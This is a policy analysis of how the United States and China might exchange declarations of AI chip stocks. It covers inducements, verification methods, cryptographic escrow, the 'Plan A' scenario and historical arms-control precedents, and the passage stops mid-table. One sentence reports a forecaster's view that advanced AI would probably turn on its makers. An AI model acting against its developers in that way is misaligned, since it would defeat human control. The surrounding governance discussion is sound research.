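In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose technology and say that states compete over the industrial resources behind it, including chips, factories, skilled people and energy. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been critical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

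They argue that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. They consider the relevant quantities to be model weights, talent, electricity and GPU-hours (the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they run), and believe none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to break any agreement while American courts would hold American companies to it.

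According to the paper, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument after one of the authors had discussed the ideas with it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the section attributes the error to both governments' AI plans of July 2025 without reporting anything from either plan that involves counting or capping.

The point about general-purpose technology is stronger. Lamberth and Scharre also compare AI to electricity and consider a complete ban on its military use unworkable. But they think governments might restrict particular uses, and they list limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to check compliance. A wide range of uses makes a total harder to interpret, but governments can still obtain one, as they do for electricity-generating capacity.

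Large clusters are also physical and visible. Daley describes them as industrial installations that need thousands of advanced chips, power, cooling and a supply chain with few alternatives. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider hardware easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. They think states can learn the broad outline of a rival's computing and power infrastructure without its cooperation.

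Dodge and Hochberg partly rely on the same fact. They want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, and they call hardware the most visible part of the supply chain, although they admit that enforcement is leaky. To block chip sales, a government has to be able to trace the chips. They could answer that stopping a sale in Singapore is easier than counting chips inside China, and the wide range of estimates for smuggled chips supports that answer.

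Visibility helps least with small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Governments would then have to monitor small sites as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues likewise want verification to cover both hidden data centres and large collections of chips scattered over many places.

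Seeing a building also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Daley accepts that one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, though five years of serious effort might make it possible. States can declare their chips without such rules, but this doesn't address Dodge and Hochberg's point about GPU-hours, since chips that run all day do far more computing than the same chips sitting idle.

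The reply also leaves open how much a given total should worry a rival. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could prove that a training run stayed below a limit, someone would still have to show that the limit reduced the danger. The same problem applies to stocks of hardware. If China declared 5 units and inspectors confirmed them, Washington would know how much hardware China had but would still have to judge how good China's algorithms were and whether the chips were serving shoppers or training a model for the army.

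## What could each side be offered?

The United States could offer China chip licences, rented computing capacity, AI products or profits, safety research, promises about how it would use a declaration, or limits on its own AI development. Washington has already bargained with chip licences, but for money rather than information. In May 2026, Beijing had still not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200. China has less to offer, mainly access to its own data centres and a promise not to race ahead if the Americans slow down.

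The leader would prefer to offer something it can withdraw if the laggard's declaration proves false, but the laggard would prefer something it can keep if the leader breaks its word.

| Inducement | Who pays | Main value to China | Can Washington withdraw it? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | The United States gives up part of its lead, and Chinese buyers pay for the chips | Compute under Chinese control | Future sales, but not delivered chips | Shrinks it |
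| Hosted compute | Cloud companies give up capacity, and Chinese customers pay rent | Compute without imports | Yes, almost at once | None by ownership, smaller by use |
| Older models or a share of profits | American companies or taxpayers | Small for models, possibly large for profits | Payments and online access, but not copied models | Small at first |
| Safety research | The laboratories that did it | Fewer accidents | No | Small, unless it also improves capability |
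| Pledges on declared data | American investigators and military planners | Protection for sites and smuggled chips | Yes, perhaps secretly | None directly |
| Limits on American development | American companies | Time to catch up | Yes, but not the time already lost | Shrinks it in capability |

### Licences to buy chips

Washington restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision within three months. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that it would again apply to sell the chip there because the White House had assured it of licences. The administration presented the reversal as a bargaining chip, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales, as Stratfor's *How US Export Concessions Could Boost China's AI Ambitions* reported.

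In December Trump announced that American companies could sell China high-end chips, including the H200, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called this a "pay-to-play scheme" in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

These fees suggest what a licence is worth. Three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*. At 15%, Washington's share would be about $2.4 billion. Washington could instead waive the fee for buyers who declared where their chips were. At 25%, the waiver on an order of that size would be worth $4 billion.

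Beijing hasn't been eager to buy the chips. FDD noted reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes. According to an account from Fudan University, Trump said after the Beijing summit in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. He first claimed that the subject hadn't come up with Xi, then that it had and that "something could happen on that". His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said the day before that chip controls were not a major topic.

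The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia has made 250,000 H200s for China. This suggests that the company hoped for approval, but it doesn't show that anyone took delivery. Washington had allowed H200 sales to China, but Beijing had held back from them. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, which those companies were using.

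China's hesitation limits what Washington could get in return for a licence. Washington offered the H200 without asking for a declaration, so Beijing is unlikely to declare its stock to get the same chip. Chinese companies might feel differently. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But the government would make the declaration, and it also wants Huawei to have customers.

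A licence for better chips, or one that guaranteed several years of supply, might interest Beijing more. But Washington would then be unable to stop sales if China cheated. The restrictions and reversals of 2025 also gave China a good reason not to depend on a supply that an American president could cut off.

The effect on the gap depends on how many chips Washington licenses. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had roughly 1.75 million, including the central estimate of smuggled chips, for a ratio of 8 to 1. Adding 250,000 H200s to the Chinese total would lower the ratio to 7 to 1. Adding a million would lower it to about 5 to 1, and three million to 3 to 1. If the American stock doubled in the meantime, the ratio after three million would be about 6 to 1, so a growing leader can sell many chips and stay far ahead,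 though by less than if it had sold none.

Stratfor also expected American concessions to embolden Beijing to seek further relaxation. If so, the first declaration might be cheap and later ones expensive.

### Do chip sales buy visibility?

The best argument for selling chips in exchange for information is that a legal seller knows its customers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If licensed H200s replaced them one for one, China would have as much compute as before, and the US government would know who had bought the chips.

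A licence could also require buyers to show where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. The second method could conceal the exact site, which would suit a buyer that fears an attack. But it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably need better protection against such tampering. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

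However, legal sales don't necessarily replace smuggled chips. In the example above, Washington could account for about 1.1 million of China's 1.75 million H100-equivalents, or 62%. After another million in legal sales, it could account for 2.1 million of 2.75 million, or 76%, but China would still have the same 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a larger stock overall.

Poorly enforced export controls may be the worst policy for visibility, because they let chips into China while giving the chips' owners a reason to hide them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours either enforcing the controls or repealing them, according to the summary of his interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Enforcement would protect the US lead, and repeal would bring purchases into the open. Licences that require location checks are a middle option, and they improve visibility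 most if buyers stop using smugglers.

### Hosted compute, older models and safety research

With hosted compute, the leader keeps the chips and lets the laggard use them. Chinese companies already rent a lot of compute abroad, so the arrangement is familiar. Hosting also gives the leader some information automatically, since a cloud company knows how much capacity each customer uses.

Hosted compute would be safer for Washington to offer than chips, because the host could switch off the service and keep the hardware if China broke the agreement. For the same reason, Beijing could depend on it less. Washington could also relax its November rule on foreign data centres for companies or governments that declared their chips. Beijing would probably see that as an offer to return something its companies already had.

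Older American models would be a weaker incentive. Chinese developers have strong models of their own and release many of them openly, so China might no longer need a model that Washington considered safe to share. The United States could later withdraw online access to a model, but it couldn't take back a copy of the weights.

A share of AI profits could be worth much more. Money wouldn't directly add to China's compute, although China could spend it on chip factories. Congress might refuse to approve the payments, and the United States could stop them at any time.

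Safety research seems the easiest thing to share because neither country benefits from the other's accidents, but some of it also advances capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts that the two governments will argue over which research directions improve safety enough to justify the capability they add. Bessent has said he expects to exchange testing practices with China in the existing dialogue, so Washington can't easily demand further concessions in return for them.

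### Promises about declared data

Washington could promise not to use a Chinese declaration to choose military targets or trace smugglers. This would address China's two main fears, and Washington would give up almost nothing immediately, but Beijing couldn't tell whether American officials were keeping the promise. For example, an investigator could read a declared list of restricted chips, open a case and say the lead came from an informant.

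Washington could make its pledge on smuggling more credible by granting retroactive licences for restricted chips that China declared by a certain date, which would give the chips' owners a legal document to rely on. The United States would give up some prosecutions in return for locating part of a hidden stock. To avoid encouraging more smuggling, it would have to exclude chips that entered China after the announcement. It would be harder to stop American officials from using the declarations to find and close smuggling routes, and losing those routes might hurt China more than prosecutions for past smuggling would.

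A pledge on targeting has a precedent. In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even after the 1999 Kargil war. The exchange shows that rivals will reveal locations when the same agreement forbids attacking them. It is weaker evidence that the pledge itself prevents attacks, because both countries can also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

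### Limits on the leader's own development

American restraint would be worth more to China than most payments, since it would give Chinese developers time to catch up. It would also be the largest sacrifice for the Americans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

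Kokotajlo thinks a leader can restrain itself without losing as much as that suggests. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks much of China's progress comes from following the Americans, so slowing American companies also slows China. This is similar to Gan's assumption that the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. China can still catch up, but Washington has longer to see whether it will reciprocate.

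The leader could also offer to let the laggard monitor it. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make an agreement easier to verify by concentrating chips in fewer countries. This suggests that monitoring could be mostly one-way. If the United States held 80% of the world's AI chips, China could monitor American data centres to check that nobody was building a system both countries considered too dangerous, while revealing much less about its own. China might also receive a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting fewer chips.

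Such a deal would avoid exposing China's weakness and resembles Liu Chong's proposal that American companies disclose first. The United States would gain Chinese acceptance of its lead and perhaps face less danger of sabotage. But it would have to admit Chinese monitors to its most valuable sites while getting little access in return.

One-way monitoring would also leave a good deal of compute unwatched. China's estimated 1.75 million H100-equivalents would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than two days if they could work together as a single cluster. The chips are actually scattered and of many types, so the run would take far longer, but they're still too powerful to ignore in an agreement that limits training. Monitoring only the United States might reassure China about American behaviour, but it couldn't show Washington that China was keeping to the same limits.

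Scher and Thiergart think the United States might not need an agreement, at least for a while. If strict export controls and strong protection of model weights preserved its lead, it could control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose a much more balanced agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs it, and each could run its own checks on the other. The two countries would then try to bring in every other country. China would get a leading role in controlling AI even though it has far fewer chips.

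The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute that the upper limit allows, so developers in both countries would have to keep new runs well below the size of those they have already completed.

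The treaty would require both governments not only to exchange national totals but also to locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at their practical speed in the 16-bit format would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10^22 operations and about five years to complete one of 10^24. Someone could still break the upper limit by linking many small clusters, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

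Under this plan, the leader would keep its chips and could still use existing models, so a larger stock of chips would still serve more customers. But it could no longer use those chips to develop more advanced models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up the American technological lead and risks leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They accept this because they think racing towards superintelligence would be riskier still, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that considers extinction very unlikely would see the United States giving up a lot for little in return. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

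### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, includes nearly every inducement discussed here. In it, an unusually wise American government persuades China to slow AI development and postpone superintelligence until 2040. "AI 2040" presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

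Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies and factories can produce. They then find existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of these chips. Finally, they move the chips to licensed "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check the other's work with monitoring devices. Alexander says these devices would take one or two years to develop. According to figures in Rodriguez and Cox, the initial devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

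In hardlyworking1's outline, in *Executive summary*, each country starts by publicly declaring its computing infrastructure while the world pauses the training of new models. Long negotiations follow, and training then resumes under joint rules. Governments therefore get nothing separate in return for declaring. China declares because it expects the whole arrangement to leave it better off. Alexander thinks it would, because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

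The United States would pay largely in knowledge. Under the authors' preferred option, "total research transparency", companies would publish nearly all their research on advanced AI, including algorithms and code, but not the weights of their models. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with two more secretive options and a complete shutdown of large-scale research. The authors' very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak are:

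| Option | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Models for customers, but no researchers | 14% |

Research transparency would narrow the gap in capability even if the United States kept all its chips. The United States couldn't take it back, because China would still know the algorithms after the agreement ended. Its proponents accept that algorithms would leak because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects, and they think outside experts would make regulation better. The shutdown would require much less disclosure, because the two governments could enforce it with compute declarations and physical inspections, without giving each other access to algorithms.

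The plan's most unusual feature is meant to stop either side from gaining if the agreement collapses. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, creating a stock that critics call "dry tinder", and Kokotajlo estimates that a renewed race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

To remove it, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If China caught the Americans cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the Americans could do the same in Canada if China cheated. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the sites are in third countries so that either side could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

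This tries to solve the commitment problem by letting each government destroy much of what the other has gained, so neither has to trust the other to keep its side of the deal. But the threat has to work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the extra chips could make matters much worse if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented AI from improving itself very quickly. In that case, a failed agreement would have supplied the compute for the race it was meant to prevent.

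### Could Plan A survive politics?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman doubts that any version of Plan A could satisfy both governments. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way to contain China. Better monitoring can't help if the two governments wouldn't both accept any division of the benefits.

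The plan accepts part of Friedman's argument and predicts that the leading American AI companies and many officials will oppose total research transparency. But Friedman assumes that Washington values its lead highly, which depends on whether Washington thinks it can control the AI it is building. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. Alexander adds that safe AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. A president who shared these views would give up the lead for much less than one who believed, as Trump has said, that whoever wins in AI wins everything. Friedman notes that Chinese leaders may also understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

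Friedman also objects to the word "trustless", which the plan's supporters use for its system of checks. Each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and believe that the other wouldn't use inspections to collect intelligence. Kokotajlo answers that rivals can cooperate while spying on each other. He compares Plan A with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. The comparison shows that some spying needn't end cooperation, but it is less reassuring about the secrecy of declared data, since the Soviets used what they learned.

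The timetable is another weakness. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own assessment found that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring was behind schedule or had not begun. Yet the scenario puts nearly all the world's AI compute under supervision within about three years. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology, but Friedman's main concern is who would compel American companies to install monitoring hardware and China to open military-linked sites.

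Friedman also finds the hostage data centres dangerous. A government that expected its rival to destroy them might strike first or seize its own, especially after a false alarm. Nuclear missiles deter partly because enough would survive a first strike to retaliate, whereas these data centres are meant to be easy to destroy. Putting them in Mongolia and Canada would put fewer lives at risk but wouldn't remove the incentive to act first.

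According to Friedman, the authors estimated a roughly 48% chance that the plan would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, even if it began well. Alexander treats this as a reason to make quick progress on safety before the agreement fails. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan contains few procedures for deciding which uses of compute to permit. Ordinary disagreements could become serious if the two sides had only the threat of mutual destruction to fall back on.

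Other critics have called chip tracking Orwellian. Alexander rejects this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan lets customers use ordinary AI services privately, with closer monitoring for research and other high-risk work.

Friedman would start with smaller exchanges, such as notifications, limited access to declared civilian clusters and conditional relief from export controls. He wants the concessions to be reversible. That favours hosted compute and renewable licences over published algorithms, which neither side could take back.

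### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic, an AI company, argues that the United States should protect its advantage in chips, which it calls the most important ingredient in AI development. It considers export controls very successful. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones because of their talent, loopholes in the controls and "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses another company's model to train its own. Dodge and Hochberg, who reject arms control for AI, also want to deny China advanced chips.

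On this view, giving China chips in exchange for an agreement would weaken its reason to want one. A large lead may also help with safety, because in the racing models a leader that is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic's leaders have proposed moderating the development of advanced AI. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

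Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the strategy has no clear goal. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has explained how large and secure a lead would have to be before Washington could relax its restrictions. Some chips get past the controls, which also encourage China and other countries to make their own. If that continues, a licence that Washington refuses to trade now may be worth less later.

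The evidence from Chinese models fits both arguments. They may be close to American models because the controls don't work very well, or they might have caught up completely if there were no controls. Nobody can observe what China would have built with more chips. The case for preserving the American lead is stronger against selling China large numbers of chips than against offering it hosted compute, which Washington could stop, or safety research, which needn't add to China's hardware.

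### Taking the benefit and continuing in secret

China might accept an inducement, declare most of its chips and use the rest for a secret project. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% of existing chips to be missed. That share of China's estimated stock would be about 26,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under four months at an H100's practical speed.

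Epoch's current 90% interval for smuggled chips alone is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, fifty times this hidden stock. Investigators with full access to Chinese sites and customer records would do far better than Epoch can from outside, but reaching 98.5% would require an enormous improvement.

Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo also thinks it couldn't keep pace with the declared projects, which would have much more compute. Kokotajlo's argument holds only while the declared projects continue, because under a complete halt a small secret project would be the only one advancing. Better algorithms could also shorten the decade, and the plan's openness would help secret developers obtain them. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors disagreed about secret projects while writing the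 scenario and remain substantially uncertain.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related problem with a more secretive alternative, in which Chinese and American officials would watch each other's laboratories without publishing the results. If researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, both governments would know, and each could use it without the other noticing because counting chips would no longer reveal much.

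What a state is offered affects how much it could gain by cheating. A state that received chips could add them to a secret project, and published algorithms would make any hidden chips more useful. With hosted compute, the leader would keep the hardware and could stop the service if it found undeclared chips, but it might not find them.

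## Could obligations be phased or made unequal?

Two governments can split a declaration into steps, so that neither reveals everything before it has received something in return. They can also give the leader earlier or heavier duties than the laggard. Cryptography helps by letting a state commit to its figures on the first day and reveal them later. But one government still has to go first at each step, and AI chip stocks grow so fast that an early figure may be of little use by the time the next step begins.

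### Who declares first?

Suppose the United States has 40 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million, roughly the tenfold American advantage that the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates. If the two governments exchange exact totals on the same day, neither can adjust its figure after reading the other's. But a government that receives a false figure has already disclosed its own total and can withhold only the next update.

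Washington could instead declare first and invite Beijing to follow. If Beijing never did, Washington would have disclosed information and received none in return. That would do little harm if Washington had declared only a national total, but could do a lot if it had listed its military clusters.

A state can also let others partly check a one-sided declaration. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a state that promises to limit its deployed missiles without any treaty partner. Public random numbers determine which silos the state must show to be empty, and satellites look inside. Satellites can't count the chips in a data centre, so a one-sided American declaration would have to rely on company records or invited visitors.

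Both governments could begin by reporting broad ranges. Washington might report 20 to 50 million H100-equivalents and Beijing 2 to 5 million. Each would learn little beyond what published estimates already show, and would lose little if the other then stopped reporting. Repeated reports would reveal more. A stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, would go from 2 million to 5 million in a year. If Beijing reported every quarter and its stock grew at that rate, Washington could infer from its first report in the next range that China had between 5 and about 6.3 million.

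Duties could also begin when a state's stock of chips passes a threshold, such as 10 million. The United States would have to declare at once, and China only after its stock had grown enough, which would take about a year at the same pace. Until then, only the United States would be exposed. China could delay its duty to declare by renting chips abroad or understating its stock, and Washington would need to know China's total to tell whether the duty had begun.

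A threshold for each site would be easier to enforce, because satellites can find large data centres. Scher and colleagues use 10,000 H100-equivalents to define the large data centres that governments could convert into monitored sites. Both countries would follow the same rule, though the United States would have more sites to declare. Owners could avoid the rule by spreading their chips over smaller buildings.

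### Sealing a declaration

A state could also commit to a full declaration without yet letting anyone read it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way to do this for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korean nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target the sites if the talks collapsed.

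Their escrow relies on hashing, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that produces it. Scher and Thiergart include the escrow among the cryptographic concepts in their report on verifying AI agreements.

Suppose a government has four data centres: A with 80,000 H100-equivalents, B with 120,000, C with 40,000 and D with 60,000.

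1. It writes an entry for each site, giving the location and the number of chips, and adds a long random number. Without the random number, its rival could hash every plausible chip count and see which one matched. A second random number, supplied by an outsider, shows that the entry isn't older than that number.
2. It hashes each entry. It then hashes A's and B's results together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together. The final string is the seal. It can be as short as 64 characters, and the government publishes it.
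3. Some months later, it opens site A by handing over A's entry, B's hash and the combined hash for C and D. The rival repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published seal. If they match, A's entry was in the original declaration. If the government has changed 80,000 to 70,000, they don't.
4. Inspectors visit A and count the chips. The rival still knows nothing about the contents of B, C or D.

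An entry can contain a second sealed message, so a state could reveal a site's location and total while keeping the chip types sealed. This would suit China, which has more to fear from revealing chip types than from revealing a total.

The North Korean design uses a grid of 151,200 points covering the country, with an entry for every point, even where there is nothing to declare. If Washington suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and Pyongyang would have to prove whether its sealed list included the place. If the site was on the list, both could wait for the scheduled inspection. If not, inspectors would make a special visit. Each question would reveal a place Washington suspected. An equally fine grid of China would need roughly 8 million points, which is still a small database.

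Seals also improve a simultaneous exchange. If both governments publish seals before either opens anything, the one that opens second can't change its figures after reading the other's. It can still refuse to open its seals, but the escrow limits the damage by letting the two sides open a few entries at a time.

The mathematics is probably the safest part. Finding two texts with the same 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any existing computer. But researchers eventually found two texts with the same SHA-1 hash, an older type. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest that each government propose a hash function it trusts and that the seal combine them, so that the seal remains secure if either function does.

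### What a seal cannot prove

A seal proves that a state hasn't changed its declaration, but the declaration may have been false when it was sealed. If the state declares 50,000 H100-equivalents at site A when the site holds 80,000, the false entry will still match the seal. A state can also seal a grid point as empty when it has a secret site there. Finding such lies takes inspectors, intelligence or informants.

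Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs to sealed records of individual warheads. These proofs show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. Applied to compute, they might show that the sealed site figures add up to the declared national total. This would catch arithmetic mistakes and inconsistent lies, but it would miss an undeclared site, because the state would leave that site out of the total too.

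The escrow also suits missiles and warheads better than chips. In Philippe and colleagues' example, North Korea first freezes production and promises not to move weapons between sites, while satellites watch for movement. Inspectors tag the weapons they find. Chips, however, keep arriving, and the lorries that deliver them look like any others. A state could fill a half-empty hall with chips from elsewhere just before a visit, unless inspectors had already tagged those chips.

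### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the leader in atomic weapons, offered to give up its advantage, but only after everyone else had accepted controls. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. Once this system was in "effective operation", with punishments for violators, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

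The early steps would have exposed the Soviet Union more than the United States. One of the authority's first tasks was to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, which required access to Soviet territory. The United States would at first share only enough knowledge to make its proposals understandable. Further disclosures would follow ratification, and control would pass to the authority in stages. Baruch left the stages, or the means of moving between them, for a later charter, so the Soviet Union couldn't tell when the United States would give up its bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the last step depended on the authority being able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

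Washington had its own reason for caution, because the benefits the plan offered would have shortened the warning time before another country had a bomb. Baruch estimated that building one from scratch might take several years. Once the authority had placed nuclear plants in several countries, a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months. Giving chips to a laggard could shorten warning time in the same way today.

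Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the opposite order. According to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, Gromyko's agreement would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The United States would have borne the risk, giving up its bombs before it had a reliable way to check that nobody else was building any.

The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission still endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of the year by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.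 Moscow could veto them in the Security Council, so they never took effect.

Baruch also insisted that no state be able to veto punishment for a violation. By contrast, the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the consensus of its Executive Council for a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also make suspected cheating harder to investigate.

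A better sequence of obligations might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. They also find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan. The case is therefore weak evidence against phasing in general, but it does show how a laggard sees a schedule that puts its own duties early and sets no date for the leader's main concession.

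The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan*, published after the 1972 Moscow agreements, presented the plan's failure as instructive for SALT II. A compute declaration would require less than the Baruch Plan did, since neither government would have to surrender its chips.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put most of the early burden on the countries that had done most of the damage, and almost every state eventually joined. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 5, developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could postpone their cuts by ten years.

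China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for expensive substitutes, often controlled by Western companies, to solve a problem they had barely caused. A later deadline only postponed that cost. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

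The money and promises of access to technology were important reasons to join, but staying out also carried a penalty. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. China and India could therefore have lost both customers and suppliers.

The London amendment also gave developing countries some protection against broken promises by stating that their capacity to meet their obligations would depend on the fund and on technology transfer. If the rich countries stopped paying, a poorer country could raise this formally and ask the other parties to decide what to do. This eased the commitment problem by tying developing countries' later obligations to earlier payments from rich countries.

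The Montreal Protocol treated countries much more equally in reporting than in cutting production. Every party had to submit figures on its production, imports and exports within three months of joining, and could give its best estimates if it lacked exact data. Industrial countries ended most CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. For compute, this suggests that both governments could report early and accept different dates for inspections or limits. Allowing estimates would also help Washington, which doesn't have a complete count of privately owned chips.

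A per-person threshold would be generous to China. Under the stocks assumed here, the United States has about 118 H100-equivalents per thousand people and China has about three. The United States would be very unlikely to accept such a rule for its main rival, because military power depends on total compute.

The ozone parties also had less to hide. A figure for refrigerant production doesn't help an enemy choose targets, and everyone benefits from a repaired ozone layer. Scientists can also detect some cheating by measuring the air, which wouldn't reveal hidden chips. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China, where production was supposed to have ended years earlier.

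### A three-stage example

Scher and colleagues describe the closest published path for compute. In their hypothetical sequence, the United States and China first make limited declarations about chips, then exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres, and only later negotiate limits. Both countries have the same duties at each stage.

The schedule below gives the United States and China different obligations. It is an illustration based on the sources and precedents discussed here, not an existing proposal. It assumes an agreed counting rule and covers sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The numbers of such sites, 200 for the United States and 40 for China, are invented.

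| Stage | United States declares | China declares | China receives | Main risks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
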